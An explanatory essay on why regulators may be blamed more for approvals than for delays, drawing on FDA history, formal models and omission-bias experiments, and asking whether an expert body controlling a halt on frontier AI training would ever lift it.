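# Blame Asymmetry in Expert Regulators: Would a Body Controlling a Halt on Frontier AI Training Ever Lift It?

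## What is the argument that regulators are blamed for approvals but not for delays?

A gatekeeper regulator is a public authority whose explicit permission people need before they may begin or resume an activity. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until FDA staff have reviewed the evidence from its trials and found the drug safe and effective. Authorities that license aircraft and nuclear reactors work in much the same way.

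For about fifty years, some economists, physicians and lawyers have argued that regulators with the power to approve or refuse do refuse too often and take too long. They attribute this mainly to uneven blame rather than to lazy or incompetent staff. Newspapers and legislators blame an official who approves something that goes on to hurt people, but hardly anybody notices when an official holds back something that would have helped. Blame asymmetry is the gap between the blame a decision-maker receives for harm that follows a permission and the blame they receive for benefits lost to a refusal or delay. If the argument is right, it should hold well outside medicine, and one possible case is an expert body with the power to decide when a halt on training advanced AI systems ends.

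### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator has to permit or withhold a product before anyone knows for certain what it will do. The product can turn out good or bad on balance, so there are four possible outcomes, two of which are mistakes. The mistakes are wrongful approval, which means permitting a product that turns out to be harmful, and wrongful delay, which means refusing or postponing one that would have done more good than harm. The table adapts one that the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok drew for *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*.

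| | The product would do more harm than good | The product would do more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator permits it** | Wrongful approval. The victims are people who used the product. Families, doctors and reporters can often trace the injury to the product, and from there to the officials who allowed it. | Correct decision. |
| **The regulator refuses or delays** | Correct decision. Nobody can name the people it spared. | Wrongful delay. The victims are people the product would have helped. They seldom know that it exists; its maker does. |

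Klein and Tabarrok illustrate the two mistakes with an invented child, little Tommy of Saginaw, Michigan. If a newly approved drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television crews film him in his hospital bed, and when he dies, reporters interview his parents. If Tommy dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never find out. Critics call the people who die because the FDA's process held up their cure the "invisible graveyard," a phrase used in a column in The New American.

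Most of these critics call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but which is which depends on the starting hypothesis. A Type I error means rejecting a starting hypothesis that is true. If that hypothesis is "this drug is unsafe or useless", a wrongful approval is Type I and a wrongful delay is Type II, which is the numbering Klein and Tabarrok use. If it is "this drug is safe", the numbering is reversed. Readers of the wider literature therefore need to check which numbering a source uses, unless it uses plain names such as "wrongful approval" and "wrongful delay".

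### Where the argument came from

The law that the critics object to grew out of a disaster that the FDA had largely kept out of the United States. Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and later in more than 40 countries, before doctors connected it with severe birth defects. In Washington an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and the drug never reached the American market. She received a presidential medal. (It helped that other countries had run the experiment she declined to run. A correct refusal normally leaves nobody to thank the official for it.)

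Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's 1990 essay *Deadly Overcaution*, the lawyer Sam Kazman called this ironic, because thalidomide was a safety problem and the safety rules of 1938 had already caught it. The amendments also ended automatic approval. Under the old law, as Henninger describes it in *Drug Lag*, a company could market a new drug if the FDA did not object within sixty days. After 1962, the company had to wait for the FDA to approve it. According to Kazman, the average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty months in 1967.

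In 1974 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman published the first well-known estimate of the harm done by the new rules. Henninger reports that Peltzman counted an average of 43 effective new drugs a year reaching the market in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after. A Cato Institute paper on drug-approval reform quotes Milton Friedman's protest that the rules were "doing vastly more harm than good". He and Rose Friedman wrote, in a passage reprinted in the collection *Quotations*, that the FDA did far less harm before the amendments "altered the pressures and incentives of the civil servants".

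Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, had by then described those pressures himself. He said in 1974 that he could not find one case in the FDA's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug, while hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count. "The message to FDA staff could not be clearer," he added. The remark circulates in several versions. Kazman prints the longest, in which Schmidt also predicts that Congress will probably investigate the individuals behind any controversial approval but will make no inquiry after a disapproval. *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, a later essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, changes Schmidt's "I" to "we" and ends with the message to staff. Henninger omits the central claim, that Congress had never investigated a refusal, and dates the remark to 1972. That date cannot be right if Schmidt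 was speaking as commissioner, because he took office in July 1973, according to the FDA's biography, *Alexander M. Schmidt*.

The versions agree in substance, but Schmidt was not a neutral witness. During his term, critics accused the agency of selling out to industry, and he described Senator Kennedy's hearings as an "onslaught" in an oral history held by the FDA (1985). He therefore had a motive to say that Congress punishes only approvals, though he may also have been right.

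The other often-repeated testimony comes from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s he headed the team reviewing recombinant human insulin, the first drug made by gene-splicing. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Klein and Tabarrok quote the story only up to that point. In his account for the Hoover Institution, Miller adds that when the supervisor went on vacation, he persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign.

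The blogger Scott Alexander, a doctor himself, took the argument up again in 2021, when delays to Covid tests and vaccines had made it topical. In the passages that Econlib quotes, he calls much of what the FDA does stupid and destructive, and yet he does not blame its staff. Officials, he writes, are "doing the best they can" under a mandate in which people will demand their heads over one bad drug and will say nothing about any number of delayed ones. He extends the same excuse to the politicians who set the mandate, because voters would turn on them too. This moves the cause a long way from the agency. If Alexander is right, a better commissioner would change little, and the agencies of other countries ought to show a similar lean. (A reader's comment on the same page says that he later partly withdrew his suggestion that the FDA is worse than its foreign counterparts, which fits.)

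### The four links

Without the anecdotes, the argument is a chain of four claims, and they need different kinds of support.

1. The victims of a wrongful approval are easier to see than the victims of a wrongful delay. This is an empirical claim about who can trace an injury to its cause.
2. Blame follows visibility. This is mainly a political claim, about legislators and the press, though it leans on some psychology about which victims move people.
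3. Officials decide so as to avoid blame. This is a psychological claim about the people inside the agency.
4. Decisions therefore lean toward refusal and delay, further than the public interest would justify. This is an empirical claim again, and it needs a yardstick for how strict a regulator ought to be.

The critics are mostly right that the harm done by approved drugs is more visible than the harm done by delay, but the difference is less fixed than the story of little Tommy suggests. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Both are common, so few patients could have known whether the drug had caused theirs. The harm became visible because somebody had counted it, and the Senate held hearings. The harm from delay can become visible too. In October 1988, AIDS activists who knew which treatments were under review, and knew that they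 would die without one, demonstrated outside FDA headquarters against the slow approval of new drugs. Kazman treats AIDS as the great exception and attributes it to gay political organisation, which patients with most other diseases lacked.

Drug companies could speak for those other patients, since a company always knows when its product is awaiting approval, but they mostly keep quiet. Writers for the Cato Institute say this is because manufacturers do not want to antagonise an agency on which their next product depends, or to alarm investors.

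The claim that blame falls so unevenly is more open to dispute. One commenter on the Econlib page, who had spent most of his career in drug safety and regulatory affairs for the industry, objected that officials "get hammered from all sides regardless of the decision they make". Criticism of the FDA since Schmidt's day gives him some support. In 1980 GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by the investigative arm of Congress to a House subcommittee, criticised the agency for taking an average of 20 months to approve a drug, 17 of which were its own time. Straight Arrow News' *Physician tells Senate* reports that, more recently, a physician complained to the Senate about the FDA's rejections of therapies for rare diseases and compared dealing with the agency to "talking to a brick wall". In a July 2026 statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a member attacked the agency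 for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. So Schmidt's "not a single instance" no longer describes Congress. These examples don't refute the weaker claim that an approval gone wrong brings more blame than an equally harmful delay. Officials who delay can also say that they erred on the side of caution, a defence unavailable to officials who approve. When beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, reached American patients about a decade late, the FDA commissioner Donald Kennedy defended the wait by pointing to evidence that some of them might cause tumours.

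Fear of blame is only one reason an official might lean toward refusal. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA gives far too much weight to errors of commission (harm from what it does) compared with errors of omission (harm from what it fails to do), and that the wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse. A reviewer who feels worse about harm she has caused than about harm she has allowed would hesitate to approve even if no committee ever called her to testify, so shielding her from hearings would remove only part of her bias.

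Miller's insulin story is only limited evidence that fear decides what officials do, though it is usually told as proof. It is a single case, and one of the two officials signed even though both had the same data and both were exposed if the drug went wrong. AIDS is better evidence, because pressure on the agency shifted towards faster approval and the agency's behaviour changed with it. It reviewed AZT, the first drug approved for the disease, in 107 days. That suggests officials do respond to blame, and can respond to blame for delay when there is any.

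Even so, a regulator can refuse often without refusing too often. The Cato Institute's *Drug Approval Overregulation* (1992) makes the stronger claim that American approval standards have become stricter than is socially optimal because wrongful approvals hurt the agency more than wrongful refusals do. One reply, from a reader of the Econlib post, is that most candidate drugs do not do what their developers hope, so a sceptical regulator will usually be correct. And once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so early approval can destroy the chance of learning whether the drug works. By contrast, Klein and Tabarrok argue that regulators learn more from wrongful approvals, because a bad drug on the market produces injuries, complaints and lawsuits until somebody corrects the mistake, while a good drug off the market produces no signal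 at all. Their argument depends on being able to withdraw the drug before it does too much damage. Judging whether the FDA has been too strict in practice requires comparing the lives its strictness has saved with the lives it has lost, and the estimates vary a good deal.

### An AI halt and a resumption body

An AI halt would be a binding national or international stop on training AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power, and a resumption body would be the expert body that decides when the halt ends, wholly or in stages. As of October 2026, no government appears to have imposed such a halt, and no such body appears to exist. The best-known call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of transformative technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence,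 meaning AI that surpasses the abilities of the whole human species. As the podcast host Liron Shapira read it out in the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the prohibition is "not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The sentence sets conditions for lifting the ban but none for keeping it, and it does not specify who would judge whether they are met. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, proposed in the debate an "FDA for AI", in which companies would have to convince independent experts that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. In support he cited thalidomide, which he said had maimed over a hundred thousand American babies, although the drug never went on sale in the United States. His opponent Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the FDA a poor analogy for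 such a general technology and expected established industries to use any such licensing power to block changes that threatened them.

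## How does unequal blame turn into a ban that stays in place?

Officials who fear blame for approvals more than blame for delays will, almost by definition, refuse some things they ought to allow. How many things they refuse, and for how long, depends on factors the anecdotes leave out, mainly how lopsided the blame is and whether anyone keeps gathering evidence during the ban.

### The approval threshold

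Suppose an activity is either dangerous or safe and nobody yet knows which. If a regulator permits it and it is dangerous, it does an amount of harm H. If she permits it and it is safe, it brings a benefit B. If she refuses, neither happens. Let p be the probability that the activity is dangerous. Permission then has an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H, and society should want it whenever the benefit is the larger of the two. Rearranging gives

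p < B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the highest probability of harm at which a decision-maker still approves. If the possible harm is ten times the possible benefit (H = 10 and B = 1), society's threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

The official who takes the decision does not feel all of H or all of B. She feels a share a of the harm, through hearings, headlines and her own conscience, and a share b of the benefit, through thanks for granting it or blame for withholding it. Her threshold is therefore

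p < bB / (bB + aH).

If the regulator feels the full harm (a = 1) but only a tenth of the benefit (b = 0.1), her threshold is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. For an activity with a 5% chance of being dangerous, permission is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 to society, but 0.095 − 0.5, or about −0.4, to her. She therefore refuses, which is rational given the harm and benefit she feels.

The bias depends only on the ratio of b to a. An official who feels a hundredth of the harm and a hundredth of the benefit decides as society would, so indifference does not produce the bias. Society accepts odds of harm up to B/H, which is 1 to 10 in the example. The official accepts odds only up to b/a times that, or 1 to 100, because blame makes her share of the harm ten times her share of the benefit.

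The blame asymmetry changes her decision only when the probability of harm is between 1% and 9.1%, so it does not make her wrong ten times as often. Below that range she and society would both approve, and above it both would refuse. Even a badly biased agency could do little damage if few of its cases fell within the range. Commissioner Schmidt's complaint about congressional hearings is evidence about the ratio of b to a, but not about how many cases fall there, which is why researchers have tried to work out thresholds for particular diseases.

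### From "too late" to "never"

A threshold of 1% is strict, but enough evidence can meet it. Suppose that an activity is safe, and that the estimated odds of harm start even (p = 50%) and halve with each year of study. The table shows when an official permits the activity for different values of b, with a = 1, H = 10 and B = 1.

| Share of the benefit the official feels (b) | Approval threshold | Years until she permits |
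|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 9.1% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0 | 0% | never |

Even a large increase in the blame asymmetry adds only a few years of delay. Lowering b from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the official ten times stricter and adds three years of waiting. A safe activity eventually gets permission as long as she feels some of the benefit and evidence keeps arriving. Three years of wrongful delay may still lead to many deaths, but that is a different objection from saying that a regulator would never approve.

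The conclusion that the official would never lift the ban requires another premise. One candidate is that b is zero, meaning that nobody blames her for a delay and she doesn't care about the lost benefit herself. Her threshold is then zero, and no finite amount of evidence can show that a risk is exactly zero. This premise seems too strong for most real agencies, since even the FDA's critics describe officials who mean well.

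The other possible explanation is that the ban cuts off the evidence. If p stops falling at 3%, society and an official with b = 0.5 both permit the activity, while an official with b = 0.1 refuses it for as long as she holds the post. The effect therefore depends on what the ban forbids. The FDA forbids companies to sell an unapproved drug but lets them run trials of it, so research continues during the ban. A halt on training large AI systems would stop researchers from learning what they can learn only by training and studying such systems, though they could still work with smaller ones.

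There is also the matter of how often the official has to decide. Let B now stand for one year's benefit, keep p fixed at 5%, and suppose the official must renew the ban every year. Each renewal costs her 0.095 in blame. Lifting the ban exposes her to an expected 0.5, all at once. Over a four-year term, four renewals cost her 0.38, so she renews and leaves the matter to her successor, who does the same sum and gets the same answer. After three such terms the officials have between them absorbed 1.14 of blame, more than double what one of them would have risked by lifting the ban, and society has given up an expected 11.4 of benefit to avoid an expected harm of 0.5. Nobody in this story decided on a permanent ban. (With a six-year term the renewals would cost 0.57 and she would lift it, which is one argument for longer terms.)

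The example shows how a ban can outlast any single person's reasons for keeping it, but it favors that result by holding p constant. If evidence brought p below about 3.8%, even the official with a four-year term would lift the ban.

### A regulator who learns while waiting

The threshold formula treats permission as a single choice, but a real regulator can usually delay the choice to learn more. Carpenter (2004) models such a regulator mathematically in *Protection without Capture*. He describes the model in terms of drugs but intends it to cover licences and permits too.

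A company submits a drug, and the agency already knows how well it works. What the agency doesn't know is the drug's danger, meaning the rate at which it will hurt the people who take it. Trial results come in continuously, and they show the true danger blurred by chance. The agency begins with a guess taken from drugs in general, with average m and variance s (the variance measures how unsure the guess is). After a time t in which it has observed x units of harm, its revised estimate is

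(m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²),

where σ² measures how noisy the trials are. The remaining variance is 1 / (1/s + t/σ²). In words, the estimate moves from the opening guess toward the observed rate of harm, and the agency grows surer as the trials go on. For example, let the opening guess be a danger of 5 with a variance of 4, let σ² also be 4, and let harm turn up in the trials at a rate of 3. After one period the estimate is 4 and the variance 2. After three periods they are 3.5 and 1.

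In Carpenter's model, approval brings the agency a political reward that grows with the number of people who have the disease and the number of citizens who will press officials on each patient's behalf. Approval also damages the agency's reputation for protecting the public, in proportion to the drug's danger. Carpenter assumes that the agency cannot win this reputation back. A recall doesn't help, because observers take it as proof that the agency made a mistake. Waiting hurts the agency only by delaying the reward, since the agency values later rewards less.

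Under these assumptions, the agency's best policy is to approve the drug as soon as its estimated danger falls to a threshold that changes over time. With nothing left to learn, the threshold would be δA, the level at which the reward just covers the expected loss of reputation. While there is more to learn, the threshold is lower by a margin that depends on the square of the remaining variance, so the agency is strictest early on and becomes less strict as the trials proceed. If δA is 3.6 in the example, the reward outweighs the expected loss after three periods, when the estimate is 3.5, but the agency still waits because the threshold is below 3.5.

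Carpenter proves that under this policy the chance of approval at the start of a review is zero for any drug, and that a larger political reward brings approval sooner. Carpenter also proves that some drugs never get approved, even though the agency in the model cannot reject a drug and can only keep reviewing it. These results don't depend on the agency being timid, since it is risk-neutral in the model.

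Blame asymmetry enters Carpenter's model through the reward A, which corresponds to bB in the threshold formula, and the loss of reputation, which corresponds to aH. When patients have nobody to press their case, A is small, the danger the agency will accept falls toward zero, and hardly any real medicine is safe enough to approve. Carpenter also assumes that patients stop pressing once they have a treatment that satisfies them. If an earlier drug cures 90% of patients, a second one earns the agency only a tenth of the reward it otherwise would. Other bans plausibly lose their opponents in the same way, as people find substitutes for whatever the ban took away.

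The model also applies to bans that stop research. If the trials become so noisy that the agency learns nothing from them, the regulator's estimate stays at her opening guess, and the margin for further learning vanishes because waiting no longer yields information. She ought then to decide at once. But if her opening guess lies above δA, she keeps the ban for good because the political reward for lifting it is low. She may well go on saying that she is waiting for more evidence.

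Carpenter wrote the paper to answer a different question, which was why large drug companies get quicker approvals than small ones. He argues that the agency has seen more of their products and so starts out less uncertain about a new one. Within limits, this helps even a company with a worse than average safety record. The model's main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that it assumes drugs arrive at a fixed rate however strict the agency becomes. In practice, a strict regulator discourages companies from developing drugs, and his results leave out those losses.

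### Officials who hide their mistakes

Carpenter's agency worries about its reputation as a whole. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, looks at the reputation of individual officials and assumes they want both to do their job well and to look competent. The title borrows a phrase that George Hilton coined in 1972 for regulators who make whichever decision draws the fewest complaints.

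Her model has a regulator, the electricity company she oversees, and an evaluator. The company's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator gets a private and fallible signal of the costs, then chooses to be tough, by opening a review that may cut the company's prices, or generous, by leaving prices alone. The right choice is to be tough when costs are low and generous when they are high. Abler regulators get correct signals more often, and each regulator knows her own ability. The evaluator, who represents the regulator's professional peers or future employers, tries to work out how able she is.

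The regulator gains W from a right decision and nothing from a wrong one. She also gains δ times the evaluator's estimate of the probability that she is able, where δ (not Carpenter's δ) is how much she cares about that estimate. The company does best when she is generous even though its costs are low, less well when she decides correctly, and worst when she is tough even though its costs are high. At the very start, the company announces which of her decisions it will publicise, and it can only reveal the truth or keep quiet.

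Suppose able regulators read the costs correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and the company can expose only tough decisions. The evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the regulator is able. If both types of regulator follow their signals, a tough decision that proves right raises that estimate to 60%, and one that proves wrong cuts it to 20%. A generous decision leaves it at 50%, because the company stays silent. When the signal points to low costs, an able regulator who is tough can expect the estimate to average 56%. A less able one can expect 44%, which is lower than the 50% she would get by being generous. If she cares enough about her reputation (δ above about 3.3 times W, with these figures), she starts being generous even when her signal favors being tough.

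A less able regulator can't play safe every time. If less able regulators were never tough, the evaluator would take any tough decision as proof of ability, so they would gain by being tough. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing her behaviour, able regulators follow their signals, while less able ones sometimes follow theirs and sometimes play safe. Prices end up too high on average, and the problem gets worse as reputation matters more.

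In Leaver's model, the fearful regulator gives the company what it wants, so the result doesn't support the view that fearful regulators refuse. Officials lean toward whoever can complain, by choosing the decision whose mistakes stay hidden. If the company exposed only generous mistakes, the same regulator would become too tough, and Leaver shows that the bias disappears when the evaluator sees every outcome or none. For drugs, the hidden mistakes are usually refusals. In an industry that could prove its regulator's refusals wrong, and had the means to publicise them, officials might well lean toward permission.

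Leaver tested the model on the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and she argues that those with short terms have to worry sooner about how peers and employers will judge them. If she is right, commissions with longer terms should open more price reviews, especially when costs are falling and a review would hurt the companies. The rival theory, that companies capture regulators with favours, predicts the opposite, because companies have more time to build close relationships with commissioners who serve long terms.

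Her data cover 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Lengthening the term from five years to six was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. The rise was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. States that changed their terms during the period, mostly by shortening them, offer a rougher comparison. The share of their utilities under review fell from 64% to 5%, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. That difference is only weakly significant, but it also counts against capture.

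Longer terms also went with lower household electricity prices, by 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year. Leaver puts the difference at about $20 per household per year, which looks too high. She multiplies by 105 million BTU, or nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours, which is more like a home's yearly use of all kinds of energy. American homes at the time used closer to 9,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which gives about $6.

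The results are stronger evidence against capture than for hiding. Commissioners with longer terms are also more experienced, and experience alone might lead to more reviews. Leaver replies that reviews fell abruptly after states cut terms, before experience levels had dropped, but she grants that a proper test would follow individual commissioners. More importantly here, the generous choice in her data is to do nothing, so the commissioners may have been avoiding complaints from the companies or may have preferred not to act.

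### What experiments show about blame

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, studied it with a case very like a regulator's. They told 53 students that a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children and that a vaccine prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. The students then gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Anyone who wanted the fewest deaths would have accepted 9 per 10,000. Only 9% of the students went that high, and 23% would accept no deaths.

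The answers changed when Ritov and Baron specified that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. Now 47% accepted the maximum. The thought of a child who would be alive if nobody had acted seems to have troubled many of the students.

In a second experiment, students would accept on average up to about 5.5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 when vaccinating their own child, and 5.75 when supporting a vaccination law. These limits fell to about 4.4 and 4.6 when students learned that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but no test could identify them, even though the overall risk was the same. A similar warning about the disease made no significant difference. This is a problem for any regulator of a new technology, because opponents can nearly always name something unknown about it.

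Someone who accepts 5.5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 deaths from disease is weighting the vaccine deaths about 1.8 times as heavily, far less than the tenfold asymmetry in the worked example. But when Ritov and Baron asked 40 students how many children the disease would have to kill before they would vaccinate, the average answer for a vaccine that kills 10 in 100,000 was 2,584, a ratio of more than 250. The bias appears with both wordings, but its size varies too much between them to be used in a formula.

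Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccination studies show a general bias. Critics of that research have objected that people may answer a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating differently from a question that makes them balance probabilities. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated a simpler experiment from 1991 with 313 American adults. In one of its stories, a tennis player hopes that his opponent will eat a salad dressing that makes the opponent ill. Some participants read that the player recommended the dressing, and others that he kept quiet while his opponent ordered it. Those who read about the recommendation judged the player more immoral and more responsible, by a little under half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. Each participant saw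 only one version, so they could not compare the two. However, participants expected more regret after inaction, the reverse of the classic finding.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. So the experiments support the claim that the public blames harmful acts more than harmful omissions, but they give weaker support to the claim that officials choose accordingly.

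Another reason for caution about officials is that, as Ritov and Baron note, most participants in this line of research show no bias, and people in positions of responsibility sometimes show the opposite bias. But a biased minority can still shape policy, and the courts seem to share its intuition. The Sabin polio vaccine occasionally causes polio, and courts have held its maker liable. The Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent polio and is less safe overall, but Ritov and Baron knew of no lawsuits against its maker.

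Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when the person deciding could not have known, makes matters worse for anyone who permits things. Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies for *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, in which students read about medical decisions and gambles, together with their results. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, yet they rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when it had ended well. The first study had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it for *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 participants, each of whom saw a single outcome, and again found that the outcome affected how people rated the decision.

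An official who follows society's threshold faithfully might permit twenty activities, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. All twenty decisions are correct, but there is a 64% chance that at least one ends in disaster. If one does, people will conclude that she reasoned badly, while they will have no outcomes by which to judge a colleague who refused all twenty.

The argument about regulators does not depend on a third psychological claim that critics often add, that people care more about a victim with a name and a face than about a number. A family that can trace a death to an approved drug will complain whether or not strangers find the victim moving. In the best-known experiment on the claim, published by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic in 2007, people gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics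 about hunger in Africa. A much larger replication by Maier, Wong and Feldman in 2023 found no such difference.

### Blame avoidance in government

Political scientists came to similar conclusions from watching governments. In his 1986 article *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about claiming credit for popular ones. He thought this was reasonable because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. One tactic he described is passing the buck, which means giving someone else a decision that is likely to make enemies.

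A legislature may create an expert regulator to avoid blame for deciding when a ban ends. It can then criticise whatever the regulator does. The regulator's specialists take on the blame but lack politicians' other ways of earning credit.

Weaver's reasoning implies a bias towards whatever people already have, rather than towards bans as such. Imposing a ban takes something away from the people who use it now, and they will object loudly. Once the ban has lasted some years, those users have moved on, and lifting it means imposing a new risk in return for benefits that nobody has yet felt. This suggests that governments will find a ban hard to impose and, later, hard to lift.

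*The Blame Game* (Christopher Hood, 2011) sorts blame-avoidance tactics by what officials change: the story they tell, who holds responsibility, or what the organisation does. The last group includes sticking to fixed procedures, deciding in groups so that no one person stands out, and not doing things that might go wrong. A gatekeeper regulator can use all of these, and refusal and further study will usually pass for proper procedure. Weaver and Hood rely mostly on cases and interpretation, so their work makes the mechanism believable but doesn't measure it.

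### When waiting is the right decision

Refusing below society's threshold can be the right decision, although the analysis so far has counted it as a mistake. The threshold comes from comparing permitting now with never permitting, but as Carpenter's model suggests, the regulator can often wait and find out more. The option value of waiting is the gain from postponing an irreversible step when the delay will bring useful information.

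In the earlier example, where the activity has a 5% chance of being dangerous, H = 10 and B = 1, permitting it today is worth 0.45 to society. If a study would show for certain whether the activity is dangerous, but waiting for the result would use up a fifth of the benefit, society would have a 95% chance of collecting the remaining 0.8. If the study found danger, the regulator would refuse permission and the payoff would be zero. Waiting is therefore worth 0.76, so society should wait even though 5% is well below the 9.1% threshold. Waiting remains better unless the delay would use up more than about 53% of the benefit.

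An unbiased regulator and a frightened one can thus both decide to wait when the risk is 5%, and an outsider who knows only p, B and H can't tell which of them made the decision. Critics who blame cowardice for every month between application and approval are including some months that any sensible regulator would have taken.

The same calculation limits this defence. A study justifies delay only if someone is running it and its results could change the decision. Waiting gains officials less if they can permit the activity, learn from the results, and withdraw permission before much harm occurs. Delay also does irreversible harm when people die during it. Carpenter adds that further information becomes less valuable as the regulator learns, so a reason that justified waiting at first may no longer be enough after several years.

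It is therefore fair to ask an official who delays a decision what she expects to learn, when, and what result would lead her to approve. Miller's supervisor at the FDA, who already found the insulin data compelling, could not have answered these questions.

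## Does the FDA's record bear the argument out?

The case that the FDA is too strict rests mostly on comparisons. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) makes three: new drugs before and after the 1962 amendments, drugs available in the United States and in other countries, and approved and "off-label" uses of drugs. Off-label uses are those that doctors choose although the FDA has not approved them. The first two comparisons include figures that outsiders can check.

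Comparisons like these can show that strictness does harm, but not why officials were strict. Officials may have feared blame, but they may also have been following the law or lacked the staff to work faster.

### New drugs before and after 1962

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted the drugs reaching the American market with a chemical formula nobody had sold before. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963–1970. Henninger's summary refers to effective drugs, but Peltzman counted every new formula, useful or not.

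The law may not have caused the fall. The number of new drugs had peaked at 63 in 1959 and dropped to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman therefore modelled what companies would have done without the law. In his model, companies want more formulas when the market for drugs is growing, which they judge from prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier. Each year they close roughly two-thirds of the gap between the formulas they want and the formulas they have. The model, fitted to only fifteen years of data, explained 80% of the variation from 1948 to 1962, including the slump after 1959. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, on average 25 more than companies actually introduced. Britain provided a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

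The loss of 25 drugs a year matters only if some of them would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors found out. Sales hardly fell, and drugs launched in 1960–62 had 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch. He estimated the lost benefit at $300–400 million a year. On pessimistic assumptions, the law saved patients from wasting $139 million on poor drugs, or only $56 million if doctors gradually abandon such drugs anyway. Weaker competition added about $50 million to the cost of drugs. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on Americans' prescription spending, though he cautioned that the figures were only orders of magnitude.

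Peltzman's method treats what doctors buy as a measure of what drugs are worth, so he also checked the opinions of people who should be better informed. Hospitals at first bought far fewer of the pre-1962 drugs than ordinary doctors did (5.6% of sales in the relevant categories, compared with 14.0%), but they had nearly caught up after four years, which supports him. The American Medical Association's drug reviews fit his argument less well. By his count, they raised doubts about 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, but only about 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He replied that the money wasted was about the same fraction of the benefit in both periods. That is true on his figures, but the share of doubtful drugs roughly halved, which suggests that the FDA was keeping out some of the worse ones.

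The Senate called Peltzman to testify in 1973. At the hearings, which Seidman describes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the FDA argued that the decline in new drugs had begun before the amendments and that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. The first point does not rebut Peltzman, because his model allows for the earlier decline. He later answered the second by saying that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list did show a significant change. An economist on the staff of a government review panel concluded that the available evidence did not support a firm judgment about the law's overall effect on consumers.

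Critics sometimes choose a baseline that makes the drop look larger. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* cites a fall from 50 new drugs a year in 1955–60, which includes the peak, to 17 a year after 1965. Peltzman's longer average is fairer and still shows a large drop. But he leaves out safety, and he attributes the drop to the cost of meeting the law's requirements. His paper is evidence for the fourth link in the argument, that the system became stricter than consumers' interests warranted, but it doesn't address whether fear of blame was responsible.

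### The lag behind Britain

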